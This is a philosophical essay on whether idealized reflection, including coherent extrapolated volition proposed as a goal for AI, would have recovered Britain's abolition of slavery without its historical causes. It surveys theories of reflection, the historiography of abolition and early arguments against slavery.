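# Whether idealized reflection would recover moral changes that history reached through non-rational causes

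## What would it mean for reflection to recover a moral change?

Idealized reflection is thinking under better conditions than people actually have, usually with more facts, more time, fewer errors and less bias. Philosophers since at least Henry Sidgwick in 1874 have used the idea to say what is good for a person, and since 2004 some researchers have proposed it as a source of goals for a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI). But economics, power, social contact or luck may have done much to cause many of the moral changes that people now regard as progress, including the abolition of slavery. If so, it is unclear whether people would have made the same changes just by thinking harder and knowing more.

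Idealized reflection recovers a moral change if it reaches the same conclusion without the events that produced the change in history. For example, a British voter in 1750 might have accepted the slave trade as an ordinary branch of commerce, without being unusually cruel, while his descendant in 1850 abhorred it. This change raises three questions that people often confuse. The first is what caused it. The second is whether the descendant's view is justified, meaning that good reasons support it, whatever its origin. The third, which is the question of recovery, is whether careful, well-informed people who started from the values of 1750 would have come to agree with him.

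It is natural to suppose that reflection could recover whatever argument brought about, and could not recover what profit or fashion brought about. Neither half of this is right. A non-rational cause of a belief is one that works without giving the believer a reason for it, such as profit, coercion or imitation. (It need not be irrational.) A rational cause does give the believer a reason, though the reason may be a bad one. Here are four imaginary people who have all turned against the slave trade:

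| | Reflection from the old values would lead to the new view | Reflection from the old values would not lead there |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational cause** | A squire who has always condemned torture reads a surgeon's account of the slave ships and changes his mind. | A merchant reads that free labour always brings more profit. In his colony this is false, and he has no other objection to the trade. |
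| **Non-rational cause** | A shipowner's son stops defending the trade once the family has sold its ships. He never examines the matter, but the surgeon's account would have moved him too. | A clerk picks up abolitionism from his new neighbours by imitation. His old values gave no weight to the suffering of Africans, and no fact or argument would have added any. |

The merchant reasoned his way to supporting abolition, but better information would undermine his reason for it and return him to his old opinion. The shipowner's son came to his conclusion in a discreditable way, though he could have reached it honestly.

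The table omits justification because it cuts across all four cells. Most readers will think there are excellent reasons for the view these people share, though only the squire holds it for one of those reasons. Whether a non-rational origin counts against a belief is a separate dispute. The right-hand column also depends on what counts as reflection. Facts and arguments don't change the clerk's view, but ten years of friendship with a freed slave might, and some would count a simulated version of those ten years as part of reflecting well. So it makes little sense to call a change recoverable without specifying the starting values and the procedure.

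Here, "moral progress" means only a change that most present-day readers endorse. The phrase does not assume moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or would think of them. Anti-realists hold either that no moral claims are true or that their truth depends on people's attitudes. Whether reflection would recover a moral change matters on both views. For a realist, a procedure that leaves the voter content with the slave trade fails to reach a moral truth. An anti-realist can still reject that result, and can wonder whether her grandchildren would reject the result of applying the procedure to her.

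### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known account of moral reflection comes from the philosopher John Rawls. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person starts from considered judgments, which he makes when he is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. He then looks for principles that account for these judgments, and revises one or the other where they conflict. He reaches reflective equilibrium when they fit together. In the narrow version, he only smooths out irregularities in his existing views. The wide version requires him to consider every plausible principle and the arguments for and against them, along with background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Nobody could finish this, so real inquiries only approximate it.

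Narrow equilibrium would leave the voter of 1750 with a tidier set of principles that still permitted the trade. Wide equilibrium could change his view, since most of its defenders let later judgments override initial ones, and some allow for a change as complete as a religious conversion. But a principle has no effect in this method until the person agrees with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that someone can meet all the conditions for a considered judgment and still be confident and grossly mistaken.

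Rawls's proposal to discard judgments that a person makes with hesitation could make matters worse. Critics give the case of someone on the far right who feels a faint pull towards equality and would have to discard it before reflection began. Suppose the voter once saw a slave ship being fitted out at Bristol and felt uneasy for an afternoon. Rawls's rule would discard the unease and keep his settled acceptance of the trade, although the unease may be his only starting point for an argument for abolition.

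### Defining value by what ideal people would want

Some philosophers go further and define value or rightness by the attitudes of idealized people. Roderick Firth's "ideal observer" of 1952, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), knows all the relevant nonmoral facts and has neither particular interests nor emotions. On the simplest form of the theory, moral judgments are the judgments this observer would make. Richard Brandt in 1979 called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid confrontation with the relevant information. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) holds that a thing is valuable exactly when people like us would tend to value it under ideal conditions. Michael Smith defended a similar account of rightness in the original symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* by Smith, Lewis and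 Johnston (1989), and developed it in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. The problem is how a moral judgment can be a belief and also be necessarily connected with motivation, when beliefs and desires seem to be separate. The connection is less mysterious if a belief about what is right is a belief about what one would favour under suitable conditions.

Lewis listed several questions that any such theory has to answer, including who "we" are. The answer matters a great deal for the slave trade, where "we" might be the voters of 1750, their descendants, or everyone alive at the time, including the enslaved people on the ships. Lewis also considered whether his theory implies that other things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different. He denied that it does, but admitted that it comes uncomfortably close.

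The conditions for ideal reflection have to be described without mentioning the verdict they ought to produce. There is a case for adding compassion to Firth's ideal observer, since critics doubt that a being without emotions would judge well at all. But adding traits such as compassion and practical wisdom to secure the right verdict can go too far. The definition then becomes circular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns in its discussion of ideal observers: the observer is ideal because she judges properly, and proper judgments are the ones she would make. Every justified change would be recoverable by definition, and the question about the voter would be trivial.

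The pseudonymous crazy88, who co-wrote an essay on the forum LessWrong comparing these theories with proposals for AI, distinguishes idealized agents from extrapolated ones. An idealized agent has certain perfections, regardless of how anyone would come to have them. An extrapolated agent is what a particular person would become by going through certain changes. Firth's observer has no past, so it makes no sense to ask how she would get from 1750 to abolition, but the voter has to get there from where he is. Recovery is therefore a question about extrapolation, and "extrapolated volition" is the usual name for what a person or group would want after a specified process of idealized reflection. Extrapolation may give more than one answer even for a single person. The philosopher David Sobel objected that a person's outlook changes over a lifetime, so idealized versions of him taken from different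 years may give conflicting advice.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI proposal at issue is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward as a goal for a future superintelligence. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his volition. CEV extends this idea to everything humanity wants. Yudkowsky states it in a sentence of eight clauses, which he describes as poetic.

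The AI is to work out what people would wish if they "knew more", as Fred would if he could see into the boxes and the voter would if he knew what happened on the ships. It is also to suppose that they "thought faster", which includes thinking better. With time, the voter might notice that his defence of the trade would equally permit enslaving Englishmen. The third condition is that people "were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky's example is a Fred who has decided to kill a man named Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The voter's case would be similar if he wished to be just and his arguments for the trade hid his interest in his dividends. Finally, people are to have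 "grown up farther together", so the AI models them influencing one another instead of each deciding alone. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, omits this last condition and lists only three: knowing what the AI knows, thinking as fast as it does, and having better self-knowledge and self-control.

The remaining clauses govern what the AI does with the results. It acts where the extrapolation converges and keeps options open where humanity's future course is unpredictable. It looks for wishes that cohere between people instead of counting votes, so a weak and confused preference in 60% of humanity might yield to a strong and clear one in 10%. People's wishes should also govern how the extrapolation is done, so that Fred has a say in which of his desires count. The last clause, that the result be interpreted as people wish, means that the procedure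 can rewrite or replace itself.

Yudkowsky added three rough measures of how well an extrapolation has gone, and called them ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability, as when some of the voter's possible later selves reject the trade and others do not. Muddle is self-contradiction, as in someone who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At short distance he would readily agree. At medium distance he would need long education and argument before the answer looked obvious in retrospect, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible. Abolition is presumably at medium distance for the voter, if his extrapolation reaches it at all.

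By these measures, reflection could fail to recover abolition in more than one way. The extrapolated voters might firmly endorse the slave trade, or their views might be too spread out to support any conclusion. In the second case, Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess, which he regarded as failing safely. This is much safer than a confident wrong answer, but it would have done very little to help a slave in 1750.

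### Why the past is a test

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to capture moral growth. Slavery once seemed normal and harmless, and he expected some common practice today to be as bad. He wanted the AI to extrapolate far enough to find the "gasp of horrified realization" in advance. His candidates, some of them playful, included sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) groups CEV with the theories of Brandt and Lewis, and likewise argues in its favour that extrapolation can allow for moral progress, whereas writing today's values into a machine would halt it.

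Nobody knows which of today's accepted practices are moral errors like slavery, so nobody can check directly whether idealized reflection on present values would expose them. But almost everyone now agrees that slavery was wrong, so we can ask whether the same procedure, starting from the values of 1750, would have led to abolition. If not, we have little reason to trust it to find present errors. A success would be weaker evidence than a failure, because people who already know the answer can adjust the procedure to produce it.

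What a failure would mean depends on what the procedure is for. As crazy88 observes, philosophers who appeal to an ideal advisor are usually trying to define a person's good, while CEV is a way for an AI to estimate it. After a failure, someone who defined right and wrong by the voter's extrapolated attitudes would have to conclude that the slave trade was not wrong by that definition. Most people would take this as a refutation of the definition. A supporter of CEV can say that the estimate was bad and look for a better method.

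Showing people the outcome and asking whether they approve would not help much. Yudkowsky imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted result once and answer yes or no, but saw that such a judge could veto a real improvement because it was shocking. The voter of 1750 would make a poor Last Judge for 1850, and there is no obvious reason to think anyone alive today would do better for 2126.

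Yudkowsky chose a procedure in a way that has the same structure as the test. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. They would ignore any advice to adopt his values, so useful advice would have to be general enough to get them out of errors they did not know they were making. He resolved to follow that advice himself. One can ask the same question about a conscientious slaveholder. CEV would have him extrapolate the volition of everyone alive, so a run in 1750 would have included the enslaved. The voter reflecting on his own is a harder case, and his position is closer to that of an AI that takes its starting values from only one part of the world.

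## What caused Britain to abolish slavery?

In 1787 a small group of activists in London, most of them Quakers, founded a committee to end the British slave trade. In 1807 Parliament banned British subjects from the trade and closed the West Indian colonies to new slaves, but it freed nobody already enslaved there. Abolitionists expected slavery to die out without new arrivals, and when it did not, they began a second campaign in 1823. The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 turned the slaves into "apprentices", who still had to work for their owners for some years, and gave the owners £20 million, about 40% of the Treasury's annual spending. After another round of petitions, Parliament ended apprenticeship in 1838. From 1807 to 1867, Britain also bribed and coerced other countries into giving up the trade. Leaving the trade, freeing the slaves and pressing other countries to stop trading were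 separate decisions that may have had different causes.

*Value evolution*, a LessWrong essay against CEV, argues that every moral advance happens because it benefits those in power. Its example is slavery in the United States, though commenters disputed much of the history. If the same explanation held for Britain, abolition would have come at about the same time without moral argument. Argument could instead have been necessary but insufficient, if abolition also needed something else, such as a friendly government. Or it could have been decisive, if Britain went from accepting slavery to ending it because of new or better arguments.

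### The decline thesis

The historian Eric Williams made the classic economic case in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He claimed that profits from slavery had helped to finance the Industrial Revolution. He also claimed that the West Indian colonies became less profitable after American independence, and that British capitalists, who now favoured free trade, got rid of a system they no longer needed. This second claim, which historians call the decline thesis, is the part of his argument that would explain abolition.

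The historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had shut down a thriving business. Figures in Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) support him. British ships carried 52% of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. According to Stamatov's *Beyond and against capitalism* (2014), investors in the slave trade normally earned a steady return of slightly under 10%.

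The British West Indies did decline in the 35 years after 1807. Their sugar output fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the decline to abolition itself, which cut off the planters' supply of new labour while their rivals went on buying slaves. If they are right, the decline cannot explain the 1807 vote, but it may have made the 1833 vote easier, since the planters had less to defend by then.

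Few historians now accept the decline thesis. In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, Wyman-McCarthy (2023) judges Williams slightly more favorably than most do. He writes that research in the 1970s disproved Williams's claim about profits, but that the claim about free-market ideology held up better.

### What abolition cost

A defender of Williams could grant that slavery enriched planters and still doubt that Britain as a whole lost much by ending it. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain lost an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They also count about 5,000 British deaths, mostly from disease, and several quarrels with other naval powers.

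Most of the 1.78% of national income that Kaufmann and Pape estimate Britain lost was income it gave up, including 0.55 percentage points from the slave trade and the business of supplying it, and 0.54 from lower exports to the West Indies. Only 0.05 points went on ships, diplomacy and courts, and 0.09 on compensation to slave owners. (The items in their table add up to 1.95, not 1.78, perhaps because some exports to West Africa appear twice.) The philosopher William MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that enforcing abolition cost Britain almost 2% of national income, several times what it now spends on foreign aid, but enforcement was a small fraction of that. The comparison with aid, which Kaufmann and Pape also make, sets government spending against a loss that was mostly forgone trade.

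Abolition was still a large sacrifice, and people at the time knew it. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 while saying they expected to lose exports to Africa. From 1835 to 1846, British consumers paid at least £5 million a year extra for sugar because import duties protected free-grown sugar from cheaper slave-grown sugar. There was a limit to this sacrifice. In 1846, after a mass campaign, Parliament equalised the duties, and sugar production in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply, along with the demand for slaves. Williams thought free trade had helped to end slavery, but in this case it considerably strengthened slavery.

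Parliament nevertheless kept paying for the naval patrols off West Africa. Gwee and Tan studied the votes on whether to end the patrols and found that ideology was the main factor behind support for them, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). This is good evidence that principle kept the policy going, but weaker evidence about how it began, since by the 1840s Britain also had an antislavery bureaucracy and a reputation to protect.

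Williams's other claim, about the Industrial Revolution, has held up better than the decline thesis. In *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, Heblich, Redding and Voth (2023) used compensation records from the 1830s to locate Britain's slaveholders. Prosperous places may simply have had more money to put into slavery, so they looked for differences in slave wealth that came from luck. Bad weather lengthened some voyages, and more of the captives died as water ran out and disease spread. Traders who had such voyages lost money and were more likely to leave the business. Heblich, Redding and Voth traced the traders to their ancestral homes and found that places whose traders had been luckier held more slave wealth in 1833. An increase of one standard deviation in that wealth raised the share of workers in manufacturing by 0.90 standard deviations and lowered the share in agriculture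 by 0.75.

They then used a model of Britain's regional economies to estimate how much poorer the country would have been in 1833 if it had never taken part in slavery. They estimated that slavery had raised national income by 3.5%, about a decade of growth at the time, and income in the most involved places by more than 40%. Capitalists gained 11%, while landowners lost just under 1% because workers left the land for the mills.

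These results fit badly with the idea that industrial capitalists had no use for slavery, but they do not measure what Britain stood to lose from abolition. Money already invested in a Lancashire mill, for example, would have stayed there. The small loss to landowners at most helps to explain why Parliament gave way in 1807. Landowners filled Parliament, but they had no such estimates, and many of them thought the West Indies were vital to the empire.

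### Class interest or a wider horizon

Other historians looked for a less direct link between capitalism and abolition. In *The Problem of Slavery in the Age of Revolution* (1975), David Brion Davis argued that class interest influenced which kinds of suffering abolitionists noticed. As Flynn (2017) explains in *Philosophers, Historians, and Suffering Strangers*, Davis thought Quaker capitalists were highly selective in attacking slavery but not the exploitation of labour closer to home. On this view, even sincere abolitionists could serve the interests of employers who wanted a disciplined workforce, because condemning slavery made wage labour look respectable by comparison and gave those employers moral standing.

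Thomas Haskell replied in 1985 that markets mattered because of the habits of mind they required, regardless of who benefited from abolition. In his account, a merchant who sends goods to Jamaica on credit has to trust strangers to pay him a year later, and has to keep his own promises to stay in business. People who live like this get used to tracing the remote consequences of what they do, and become more confident that they can control them. Haskell (1998), in *Responsibility, Convention, and the Role of Ideas in History*, calls this an enlarged "causal horizon".

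Haskell next connects foresight to responsibility. He asks his readers to imagine a stranger who will starve next week in a distant country. Any of them could sell a car, fly there and save him, so their decision to stay home is a necessary condition of his death. Yet they feel little guilt, because people don't ordinarily fly abroad to rescue strangers. If they could save him by pressing a button, Haskell thinks they would be monsters not to press it. The principle that one should help strangers applies in both cases, which differ only in the technique available.

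For most of the eighteenth century, the slave was like the starving stranger. Britons could pity him, but they thought slavery was an unavoidable evil. Then Quakers, who were experienced in business, helped to develop mass petitions and consumer boycotts. As these became familiar, people could see that doing nothing about slavery was a choice, and pity turned into a sense of obligation. The argument depends on people already believing that they ought to help strangers, a belief that did not come from markets. Haskell explicitly does not assume that the market elevates morality, and he thinks the same foresight is just as useful for "brutal schemes of self-aggrandizement". Boston Review nevertheless summarises his theory as saying that trade also teaches sympathy for the other party.

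Davis and Haskell disagree about why abolitionists cared more for slaves than for factory hands. Davis thinks it suited their class interests. Haskell thinks everyone is selective in this way, because nobody accepts responsibility for everything he could prevent, and that convention sets the limit. The disagreement has some bearing on whether reflection could recover abolition. If Davis is right, reflectors with different interests might have overlooked slavery and attacked something else. Haskell thinks commerce made people better at seeing consequences. Two of Yudkowsky's conditions, that people know more and think faster, might give reflectors the same ability without commerce.

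John Ashworth, a historian of the United States, joined the debate in 1987, agreeing with Davis that class was central but emphasizing the spread of wage labour. He argued that a society of wage earners came to depend on the family and the individual conscience to hold it together, and that slavery was an affront to both.

Stamatov presents several facts that are hard for Davis and Haskell to explain. French capitalists in the same period, and Catalan ones in the late nineteenth century, firmly supported slavery. British slave merchants should have had the widest causal horizons, since they ran complicated long-distance ventures in a nearly free market, but he finds that none of them became an abolitionist. (John Newton, the best-known convert, had been a ship's captain rather than a merchant.) The merchants argued in public about how to organise the trade but never acknowledged the suffering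 of the people they shipped. Even among the Quakers, the pressure for abolition came from religious reformers, and many of the richest merchants adopted the cause only because of that pressure.

The slave merchants are fairly weak evidence against Haskell. They had an obvious motive for not caring, and he was describing a precondition for humanitarian action, which would not lead everyone to act. The French and Catalan cases are more damaging, particularly to Davis, because they suggest that capitalists could be comfortable with slavery as long as nobody else challenged it.

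### Dissenters, petitions and revolts

Kaufmann and Pape think most Britons already regarded slavery as immoral by the mid-eighteenth century but were unwilling to act. They credit the change to Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England and faced legal penalties for it. Dissenters saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system, and believed that God punishes nations. In a 1783 pamphlet, Quakers asked, "can it be expected that this great iniquity will go unpunished?" Britain lost its American colonies that same year, and many people saw the loss as the start of God's punishment.

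Fear of divine punishment is a reason, and so a rational cause, but most people today would condemn slavery for a different reason. In this respect the Dissenters were a little like the merchant who opposed slavery because he thought free labour was always more profitable. If better-informed reflectors stopped believing that God punishes nations, they would lose much of what made abolition seem worth any sacrifice. They might keep the Dissenters' other reason, that slavery was contrary to natural justice. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, made this argument in 1774 and wrote that if only slaves could work the sugar islands, it would be better to leave the islands uncultivated forever.

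The Dissenters were few and had little access to political power before 1832, and they relied mainly on petitions. Abolitionists sent Parliament 102 petitions in 1788 and 519 in 1791–92. The 1791–92 petitions carried about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the adult male population. The House of Commons voted for abolition in 1792, but the Lords stalled. The French Revolution then frightened conservatives away from any reform, and bill after bill failed narrowly in the Commons.

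By 1806 circumstances were more favorable to abolishing the slave trade. Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies, so abolition no longer looked like a French idea, and the British victory at Trafalgar had made the empire safer. William Pitt, the prime minister, had supported abolition but never made it government policy. He died in January, and the coalition that replaced his government was determined to pass abolition. Conservatives who wanted to look responsive to the public also found ending the slave trade less alarming than widening the vote.

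Emancipation came after the Reform Act of 1832 widened the vote. Dissenters then made up about 21% of the electorate and often held the balance between the parties. Antislavery societies asked candidates to pledge their support and published lists of who had pledged and who had refused. Between 140 and 200 pledged candidates won seats. In May 1833 the societies presented 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the balance of power at home mattered most, and that without it the Dissenters would almost certainly have failed.

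Enslaved people also contributed to abolition. In 1791 the slaves of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began a revolt that took France's richest colony out of the slave economy. It showed the British how dangerous slavery was, but it also helped to associate abolition with revolution and bloodshed, especially in France. The revolt in Jamaica in 1831–32 aided the British campaign more directly. It helped persuade members of Parliament that slavery threatened the colonies. The planters' militias then killed hundreds of black people, burned Methodist and Baptist churches and tried to court-martial two missionaries. This disgusted the public, including many of the Dissenters who were about to get the vote.

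### The American Revolution and moral capital

None of this explains why a movement formed in 1787, when people had disapproved of slavery for much longer. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown addresses this question in *Moral Capital* (2006), emphasising the gap between holding a value and acting on it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about the book, he says people usually respond to an uncomfortable practice by finding ways to justify it. He compares slavery with eating meat, which he thinks people know is cruel but keep doing because everyone else does.

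On his account, the American Revolution disturbed this arrangement. Before it, everyone in the empire except the slaves benefited from keeping quiet. During the dispute, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, so both sides conceded that slavery was blameworthy. After the war, many Britons worried about the character of their empire and were open to proposals for reforming it. Opposing the slave trade became a way for the nation, and for particular groups within it, to show virtue. Wyman-McCarthy's examples are Evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable and Quakers who wanted to strengthen their identity as a denomination. The war also removed the North American slaveholders from the empire. Brown thinks they would have treated any interference from London as intolerable if they had stayed.

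Brown does not doubt the abolitionists' sincerity, but he thinks almost all of them had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much. He thinks this is how people normally come to act on a principle. Thomas Clarkson, whom he considers the most important abolitionist in England, was in his twenties when the movement began and hoped to make his name through it.

Brown now gives more credit to new ideas than he did when he wrote the book. Defenders of slavery had long claimed that slaves were prisoners taken in a just war, whose captors had spared their lives. By the later eighteenth century, critics had made this look like a convenient fiction. This is a clear case of people losing a justification because it was a bad one, but the loss did not by itself create a movement against slavery.

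### Could slavery have survived?

MacAskill relies heavily on Brown in arguing that abolition was contingent, meaning that history could easily have gone another way. He rejects the decline thesis and doubts that industrialisation would eventually have ended slavery. Machines were slow to take over cotton and sugar harvesting, and slaves have also worked as servants, craftsmen and managers. He doesn't see a general trend towards free labour either. Serfdom grew harsher in parts of Eastern Europe after the Black Death, slavery in China came and went until 1909, and Nazi Germany used about 11 million forced labourers.

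The historian David Eltis has suggested that liberal ideas made abolition likely, because people who believe in equal rights find it hard to keep defending slavery. MacAskill agrees that inconsistency creates some pressure, but he thinks societies can tolerate it for a very long time. For example, the United States drafted men to fight in Vietnam, and its constitution still permits forced labour as a punishment for crime. He also points out that the campaign nearly stalled. In 1824 Thomas Fowell Buxton, the abolitionists' leader in Parliament, would reportedly have been satisfied if slavery had ended within seventy years. MacAskill concludes that we should be open to the idea that, without this campaign, slavery might still be legal and widespread.

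The claim that the British abolition movement was an accident of the 1780s is much weaker than the claim that slavery might have lasted until now. Wyman-McCarthy observes that Brown stresses the contingency of the moment, while MacAskill stresses the contingency of the activists' choices. Brown called the movement a historical accident in *Moral Capital*. In the interview, he says that today's worldwide consensus against slavery was not inevitable, but declines to call it unlikely or highly contingent. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. A delay of a hundred years would have been a catastrophe for millions of people, but it is compatible with slavery ending in nearly every version of history.

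MacAskill admits that abolition spread around the world in a single wave, so there are no independent cases to compare. This makes it as hard to show that abolition was contingent as to show that it was inevitable. If Britain had not acted, someone else might have, just as a second inventor is often close behind the first. Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, seven years before the London committee met, which shows that the British campaign was not the only possible starting point. The two cases were not fully independent, though, since Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic were in close contact.

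MacAskill also leaves most slave resistance out of his discussion. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* quotes his explanation that he is interested in the surprising parts of the history and that, in Brown's words, the causes of resistance "do not seem particularly mysterious". That is a reasonable basis for choosing a topic, but ignoring predictable causes is a poor way to estimate how likely abolition was. If enslaved people can be relied on to resist, their resistance is a constant pressure against slavery, which makes abolition less contingent. However, slavery had survived slave rebellions since antiquity.

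It seems to me fair to grant MacAskill that the date of abolition was highly contingent, and to leave open whether abolition itself was.

Even if abolition depended on contingent political events, people reflecting under ideal conditions might still have concluded that slavery should end. The campaign needed Pitt's successors, a reformed electorate and the defeat of the House of Lords, whereas those people would only need to reach a conclusion.

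### How much argument mattered

The decline thesis implies that argument made no difference to abolition, but the evidence against that thesis is strong. Davis and Ashworth hold that antislavery ideas did move people, and that class relations help to explain why those ideas spread when others did not. On their accounts, argument was necessary but insufficient, and its success owed a good deal to class relations rather than to its merits. Argument was also necessary but insufficient on Haskell's account, because the duty to help strangers did little for slaves until people could see how to act on it.

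Kaufmann and Pape give argument the same role, but for a different reason. They hold that Dissenters would not have mobilised without their beliefs, or won without a favourable balance of power. Brown holds that people acted on an old conviction once a political crisis made it useful to do so. MacAskill comes closest to treating argument as decisive, because he gives so much credit to thinkers and campaigners. But even on his account argument was not enough by itself, because they succeeded in an unusual period when values were open to change.

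If disapproval of slavery was already common, as Brown and as Kaufmann and Pape argue, the voter of 1750 may have been closer to abolition than his behaviour suggests. But as Stamatov points out, people who pitied slaves could have settled for regulating the trade, as several reformers proposed. The abolitionists' new claim was that the trade was wrong however profitable it was and had to stop at once. Reflection would have had to bring the voter to this view, which still fell well short of what most people now believe. According to Brown, nearly all the abolitionists expected freed slaves to go on working much as before, and almost every European on their side still thought Africans inferior.

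## Why did arguments against slavery exist for centuries before they won?

The campaigners of 1787 had few entirely new arguments against slavery. At least one writer had condemned slavery itself, not just its cruelties, more than a thousand years earlier. So something besides a lack of arguments must explain much of the delay. If more time and information would have overcome that obstacle, idealized reflection might have too.

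In about 379, Gregory, the bishop of Nyssa in what is now Turkey, attacked slaveholding in a homily on Ecclesiastes. *The 'Whole Humanity'* (2009) describes it as the fiercest condemnation of slavery in any surviving ancient text. But according to *The Unimagined Good* (Nielsen, 2026), almost everyone ignored the homily, and it neither started a movement nor changed church teaching.

The French jurist Jean Bodin, in his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576), compared the just-war defence of slavery to the charity of robbers who boast of sparing their victims' lives. Some people said slavery must be natural because it was so old and widespread, and he answered that human sacrifice had been too. The just-war defence nevertheless remained respectable for about another two hundred years.

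In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent a petition against slavery to their local Quaker meeting. They asked its members to treat others as they would wish to be treated, whatever their descent or colour, and reminded them how Europeans at sea feared capture by Turkish slavers. The meeting found the matter too weighty to decide and passed it to a higher meeting, which did the same. The highest meeting also declined to decide, and the petition was forgotten until 1844.

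Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados, published a book in 1737 that called slaveholding Quakers apostates. Quaker leaders in Pennsylvania disowned him. In 1758, they agreed to discipline members who bought or sold slaves.

### Were Gregory's hearers committed to his conclusion?

Breedlove and Fogleman (2024), in *Mirrors of Death, Images of God*, find three central premises in the homily: human beings share one nature, that nature is free, and God has made them the rulers of everything that lacks reason. The translation in Pearse (2019), in *A fuller extract from Gregory of Nyssa on the evils of slavery*, supports a slightly longer version:

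1. God made human beings in his own image and gave them a free nature.
2. He gave them authority over animals and things, but not over one another.
3. He does not take back his gifts, so even he would not reduce them to slavery.
4. Nobody has more authority than God.
5. Therefore nobody can rightfully own a human being.

Gregory also argues against the claim that masters are a superior kind of person. He says that master and slave breathe the same air, fall ill in the same way and turn to the same dust. The master has only a contract to prove his ownership, and worms could eat it.

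A Christian in the congregation would have accepted most of this. Augustine, who was much more influential, wrote a generation later in *The City of God* that God meant rational creatures to rule only over irrational ones. Yet he concluded that slavery was a just punishment for sin. In effect he rejected the third premise, because God might make people free and still take away their freedom when they did wrong. Gregory's answer was that God had already called mankind back from slavery to sin, but one could take this to mean only that God had freed people's souls.

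Gregory's argument depends on two senses of the word "free". A slave in chains still has free will but not the legal status of a free man, and Gregory moves from the first sense to the second without much argument. His second premise, that no human being may rule another, also seems too broad, because it would condemn emperors and magistrates as well as slaveholders. A listener who respected the emperor therefore had grounds for thinking that Gregory had overstated his case. Such a listener could also cite the New Testament's instructions that slaves obey their masters.

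A contemporary who accepted all four premises in Gregory's sense had to accept his conclusion. But someone who shared nearly all of Gregory's beliefs could reject it without giving up much. Gregory and Augustine were both learned and worked from the same scriptures, and no missing fact would have settled their disagreement. In Yudkowsky's terms, extrapolating a fourth-century Christian's volition might have produced a large spread.

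There is also some doubt about what Gregory wanted his hearers to do. He never asked for a change in the law, and Huffmaster (2019) reads the passage as a statement about God's authority more than an attack on slavery as an institution. Other scholars think his real target was the pride of slave owners. Breedlove and Fogleman reply that this underplays how much he says about freedom. His family seems to have freed slaves when they took up the ascetic life, and a listener could have followed their example without imagining a world without slavery.

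### Blaming slavery for its effects

Gregory expected slave owners to admit that they were made of the same stuff as their slaves, but many defenders of Atlantic slavery would not. They adapted Aristotle's idea that some people are slaves by nature. They argued that it is permissible to enslave people who naturally lack some quality, such as the ability to reason about what to do, and that Black people naturally lack it. *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* (Jorati, 2025) examines in detail a popular reply, which disputed that any such lack was natural. Opponents of slavery argued that if enslaved people seemed idle or ignorant, slavery had made them so.

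Abolitionists argued that Black people were not naturally inferior to white people. In 1754 John Woolman, a Quaker tailor in New Jersey, asked white readers to imagine what they would be like if they and their ancestors had lived in constant servitude, without books or good company. John Wesley pointed out in 1774 that Africans in Africa, who had the same motives and opportunities as Europeans, were not inferior to them. The Quaker Anthony Benezet taught Black pupils in Philadelphia and found the same variety of talent as among whites. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, argued in 1789 that the conditions of slavery were enough to explain any apparent inferiority. In 1794 Absalom Jones and Richard Allen, Black clergymen who had grown up enslaved, proposed that white readers test the question by giving some Black children the same education and prospects as their own and seeing how they turned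 out.

Unlike Gregory's argument, the effects-of-slavery argument turned part of the dispute into a question of fact. It also explained how white people could sincerely mistake the effects of slavery for the effects of race, since the two are easy to confuse where nearly every Black person is a slave. The voter of 1750 might have rejected Gregory's theology indefinitely, but if his defence of the trade rested on natural inferiority, good evidence would have refuted it.

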